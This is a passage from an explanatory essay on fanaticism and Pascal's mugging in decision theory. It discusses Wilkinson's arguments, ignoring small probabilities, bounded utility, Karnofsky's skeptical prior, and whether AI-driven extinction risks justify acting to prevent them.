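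Wilkinson's most original argument involves the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilization, about which historians know little. Suppose Maria judges options by the total value of everything that ever happens, and is extremely unsure how good life was there. Because she is so unsure, a small certain good hardly changes the probability that the total reaches any given level. A one-in-a-million chance of a vast good can raise that probability by more at every level, so she should prefer the gamble. Yet she knows that if archaeologists discovered exactly how good life had been, she would prefer the certain good whatever they found. Wilkinson finds it deeply irrational for Maria to keep a preference that she knows any answer would reverse.

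But fanatics can end up in the same position. Take the St. Petersburg game, which gives 2 units of value with a chance of 1/2, 4 with a chance of 1/4, 8 with a chance of 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every actual prize is finite. Suppose a fanatic has a ticket for one game and could exchange it for a ticket to a second, identical game. Whatever she won in the first, she would give up the prize to play the second. She therefore knows that she will want to switch once she learns the result, yet the tickets are equally good now. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories have a version of this problem even if they don't use expected value.

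In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines this argument of Wilkinson's and a related one from Beckstead and Thomas, and finds neither persuasive. The general principles behind the arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism, though they support it if they apply only to gambles with a limited number of outcomes. So Wilkinson has shown that rejecting fanaticism has serious drawbacks, but not that accepting it has lesser ones.

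Fanaticism also gives infinite rewards priority over everything else. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that an infinite reward is impossible. If they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for one instead of building a very good society. After each failure, the remaining chance would be smaller but would still outweigh everything else.

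Kosonen's example "Pascal's Hell" undermines the common argument that maximizing expected value gives better results in the long run. Satan offers humanity a gamble with a minute chance of an enormous number of happy planets, and fifty years of torture if humanity loses. Humanity accepts 20 million times in a row and almost certainly suffers for a billion years without winning.

### Ignoring small probabilities

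The oldest way to keep tiny probabilities of enormous losses from deciding what we do is to treat those probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714. The French naturalist Buffon later set the limit at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, because he reasoned that nobody of that age worries about that risk. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that no rule for practical decisions can demand perfect precision, so people must be free to treat a chance close enough to zero as zero.

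Wilkinson replies that the new rule would also need some leeway. If people may ignore any probability below 1 in 10,000, they should be free to ignore one slightly above it, then one slightly above that, until they may ignore every probability.

Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) argues that people who follow expected value can end up needlessly "poor and on death's door", because they live only once and make too few choices for rare wins to make up for the losses. Wilkinson thinks this is reasonable for someone planning their own life, but less so in ethics, where many people make separate gambles and the rare successes benefit everyone. That reply assumes that somebody eventually wins, which is not true at odds like those in Pascal's Hell.

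A more basic objection is that the result depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities, since any outcome becomes improbable if it is described in enough detail. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening, and an analyst describes 1,000 equally likely ways it could happen, each with a chance of 0.005%. If the analyst ignores any possibility with a chance below 0.01%, the whole 5% risk is ignored. If the analyst sorts the same scenarios into ten groups of 100, each group has a chance of 0.5%, and the full risk counts. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that theories that ignore unlikely possibilities can't escape this dependence.

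Tail discounting avoids the simplest form of the problem. It ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at the extreme ends. With the same threshold, it would drop at most the worst one or two of the 1,000 scenarios. But its results depend heavily on the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that it rates a chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives no better than a chance just above it of creating a single life. Cibinel (2023) argues that precise procedures of this kind either produce fanatical verdicts of their own or lead to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

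The same difficulties affect Razdan's proposal, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, to build a threshold into AI agents. The agents would ignore extreme outcomes with negligible probability, so that nobody could exploit them with offers like the mugger's. Somebody would still have to decide how an agent divides up the possibilities.

#### Can someone exploit a person who uses a threshold?

*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) shows that people who ignore small probabilities can fall victim to a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss.

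Suppose Anna ignores any chance below 0.01%. She enters a draw that she has a 0.5% chance of winning. The prize is a 1% chance of a million extra years of happy life. Her overall chance of those years is 0.005%, so she ignores it and gives up a day of her life to change the prize to one certain extra year. Then she wins the draw. The original prize would now give her a 1% chance of a million years, which is well above her threshold, so she gives up another day to change back. She has lost two days and has the same prize she started with. If she had lost the draw, she would have given up one day for nothing.

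Anna has violated independence, the principle that a preference between two prizes shouldn't change just because both now depend on winning the same draw. Ranking prizes by expected value never violates it, because a 0.5% chance of winning reduces the expected value of both prizes by the same factor.

If Anna had looked ahead, she would have seen that she was going to change back and would have refused the first trade. She could also have made a plan and stuck to it. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* responds that other series of trades can exploit even people who look ahead, and that sticking to a plan has its own problems. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls exploitation the "one big problem" with tail discounting, which otherwise avoids the difficulties with dividing up outcomes.

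The money pump is not much of a practical danger to Anna, because exploiting her takes someone who knows her threshold and can offer her the right draws, whereas anyone can rob Bostrom's Pascal with a large promise. It matters more as evidence that Anna's preferences are inconsistent.

### A limit on value

Another way out is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. Suppose no reward could be worth more to Pascal than a quadrillion happy days. At odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the mugger's best possible offer is then worth a tenth of a happy day, so Pascal keeps his wallet. Weitzman's limit on the value of avoiding the end of civilization worked in a similar way.

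A limit fits standard theory better than a threshold does. Expected utility theory multiplies probabilities by utilities, which need not be proportional to value, and Kosonen explains that its usual axioms require utilities to be bounded. A limit does not rule out every long shot, though. If Pascal thought the odds were 1 in 100 trillion, the same limit would allow an offer worth up to ten days, and he would pay.

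The limit also has odd effects when outcomes come close to it. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, 10 billion years of happy life are already very close to the limit. A person chooses between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Because the extra happy years add almost no value, the extra second of misery can decide the choice in favor of the first bet.

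If the limit applies to the whole world's value, what happens in other places and times affects what people should do here. Beckstead and Thomas object that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty can't be trivial, however well life went in distant galaxies long ago. A limit on badness is even harder to accept, because after enough suffering, another million victims would make the world almost no worse.

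Even people who think there is probably a limit on utility may not escape fanaticism. A popular approach to moral uncertainty is to average the utilities that different theories assign, weighted by one's confidence in each theory. If a person gives any weight to a theory with no limit, the average has no limit either. Beckstead and Thomas see this as a problem for anyone who uses expected utility to handle moral uncertainty, and some philosophers avoid it by acting only on the theory they find most likely.

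### Karnofsky's skeptical prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the mistake was taking the estimates at face value. In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), he argued that people should combine any estimate with a prior, meaning what they would have expected before seeing it. The weaker the evidence behind the estimate, the closer the result should stay to the prior.

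In a simple version, a donor's prior for the good done by an unfamiliar project follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody estimates that the project does x units of good, with an error that also follows a bell curve. The adjusted figure is

adjusted estimate = x × 1 / (1 + error²)

where the error is the estimate's standard deviation. If the estimates are so rough that the error is as large as x itself, bigger claims soon become less persuasive:

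| Claimed benefit | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | about 0.001 |

On these assumptions, the mugger weakens his case by raising his offer. Karnofsky's advice also works well for ordinary charities. A donor knows roughly how much good most projects do, so they can assume that an estimate a hundred times higher is probably a mistake.

For vast claims, though, the adjustment comes mostly from assuming that benefits follow a bell curve. The curve gives a benefit more than ten standard deviations above the mean a chance of less than 1 in 10²³, so a donor who uses it has effectively ruled out such benefits before hearing any evidence. With a fatter tail, the adjustment would be much smaller. The argument is therefore only as good as the reasons for choosing that prior, which are weak for events without precedent. It is still a good reason to distrust a program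 that promises to cut the risk of extinction by an exact amount but has no results to support the figure.

### Risks of the size in the surveys

The median AI researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad is 500 times Buffon's threshold of 0.01%. The XPT superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction caused by AI is 38 times the threshold. An analyst could bring either risk below the threshold only by splitting it into many small scenarios. The *Pascal's mugging* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum notes that people sometimes use the term for any case with high stakes, although it applies only when the probability is also very small.

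A government can justify acting on such risks without relying on astronomical numbers. The $10 billion program from the previous section lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that prevents 800,000 deaths on average, at a cost of $12,500 each. U.S. agencies value a life far more highly, at about $10 million.

The problem reappears when one person asks whether to contribute. A $1,000 gift pays for one ten-millionth of the program, so it lowers the risk by about 1 in 100 billion. That is far below Buffon's threshold, but the gift would still count under Monton's, which is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Whether the gift counts also depends on what the threshold applies to. Tail discounting applies it to outcomes, so a 5% chance of extinction counts, and so does any change to that chance. A rule that ignores small chances of making a difference would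 exclude the gift.

Voting has the same structure. One vote almost never decides a national election, but many people think it is worth casting because the result affects millions. If all 10 million donors declined to give because their own effect was tiny, the program would never happen, although together they could have saved 800,000 lives on average. Kosonen discusses the idea that people should consider what they can achieve together. But no donor controls what the others do. A donor who cares only about results has to compare the options available to them, and one is to keep the $1,000 while everyone else gives.

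Kokotajlo (2018) argues that it is hard to reject mainstream efforts to protect the long-term future without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He thinks it is naive to call such efforts a mugging, and equally naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even at odds of one in a quadrillion. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* adds that the comparison with seatbelts has limits, because wearing a seatbelt is almost no burden and is part of reducing a larger lifetime risk. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people should make any sacrifice whatever for one-in-a-million odds of a very large benefit.

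#### How much is at stake?

The $1,000 gift to protect humanity saves 0.08 lives on average if only people now alive count. Wilkinson cites a GiveWell estimate that preventing a young child's death from malaria costs $3,710, so $1,000 spent on malaria prevention would save about 0.27 lives. Protecting humanity does more good only if the loss of future generations makes extinction at least 3.4 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Many people would accept that without believing that there will be astronomical numbers of future people.

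Some arguments do use astronomical numbers. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. A 1 in 10^15 chance of preventing extinction is then worth ten lives. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) uses this kind of reasoning in a new version of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger in a pub asks for a free pint of beer. The stranger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and a minute chance that the drink will affect it, without appealing to magic.

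The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes these calculations for assuming that humanity will survive almost indefinitely once it gets past the present danger. To have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average risk of extinction of about 1.4 in a million per century. Suppose instead that every century carries the same risk r, and that each century humanity survives has value v. The expected value of the future is then

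v × (1 − r) / r

and removing the whole of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century, whether r is high or low. A higher risk gives people more to remove, but it also means that the future they save will probably be shorter. With a risk of 5% per century, humanity can expect about 20 more centuries, not 10 million. The stakes in the pub fall by a factor of 500,000, and the drink is worth 0.00002 lives.

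People who defend the larger numbers often reply that the present is unusually dangerous, and that the risk will fall sharply once humanity has safe AI or has settled other planets. Thorstad thinks this needs much stronger evidence than anyone has offered, since the risk would have to fall very low and stay there. But such a fall can matter even if it is unlikely. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century after this one, humanity's expected future is at least 100,000 centuries, and nearly all of its value comes from that scenario. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 should still expect about 100 centuries from it, five times as many as from a constant 5% risk.
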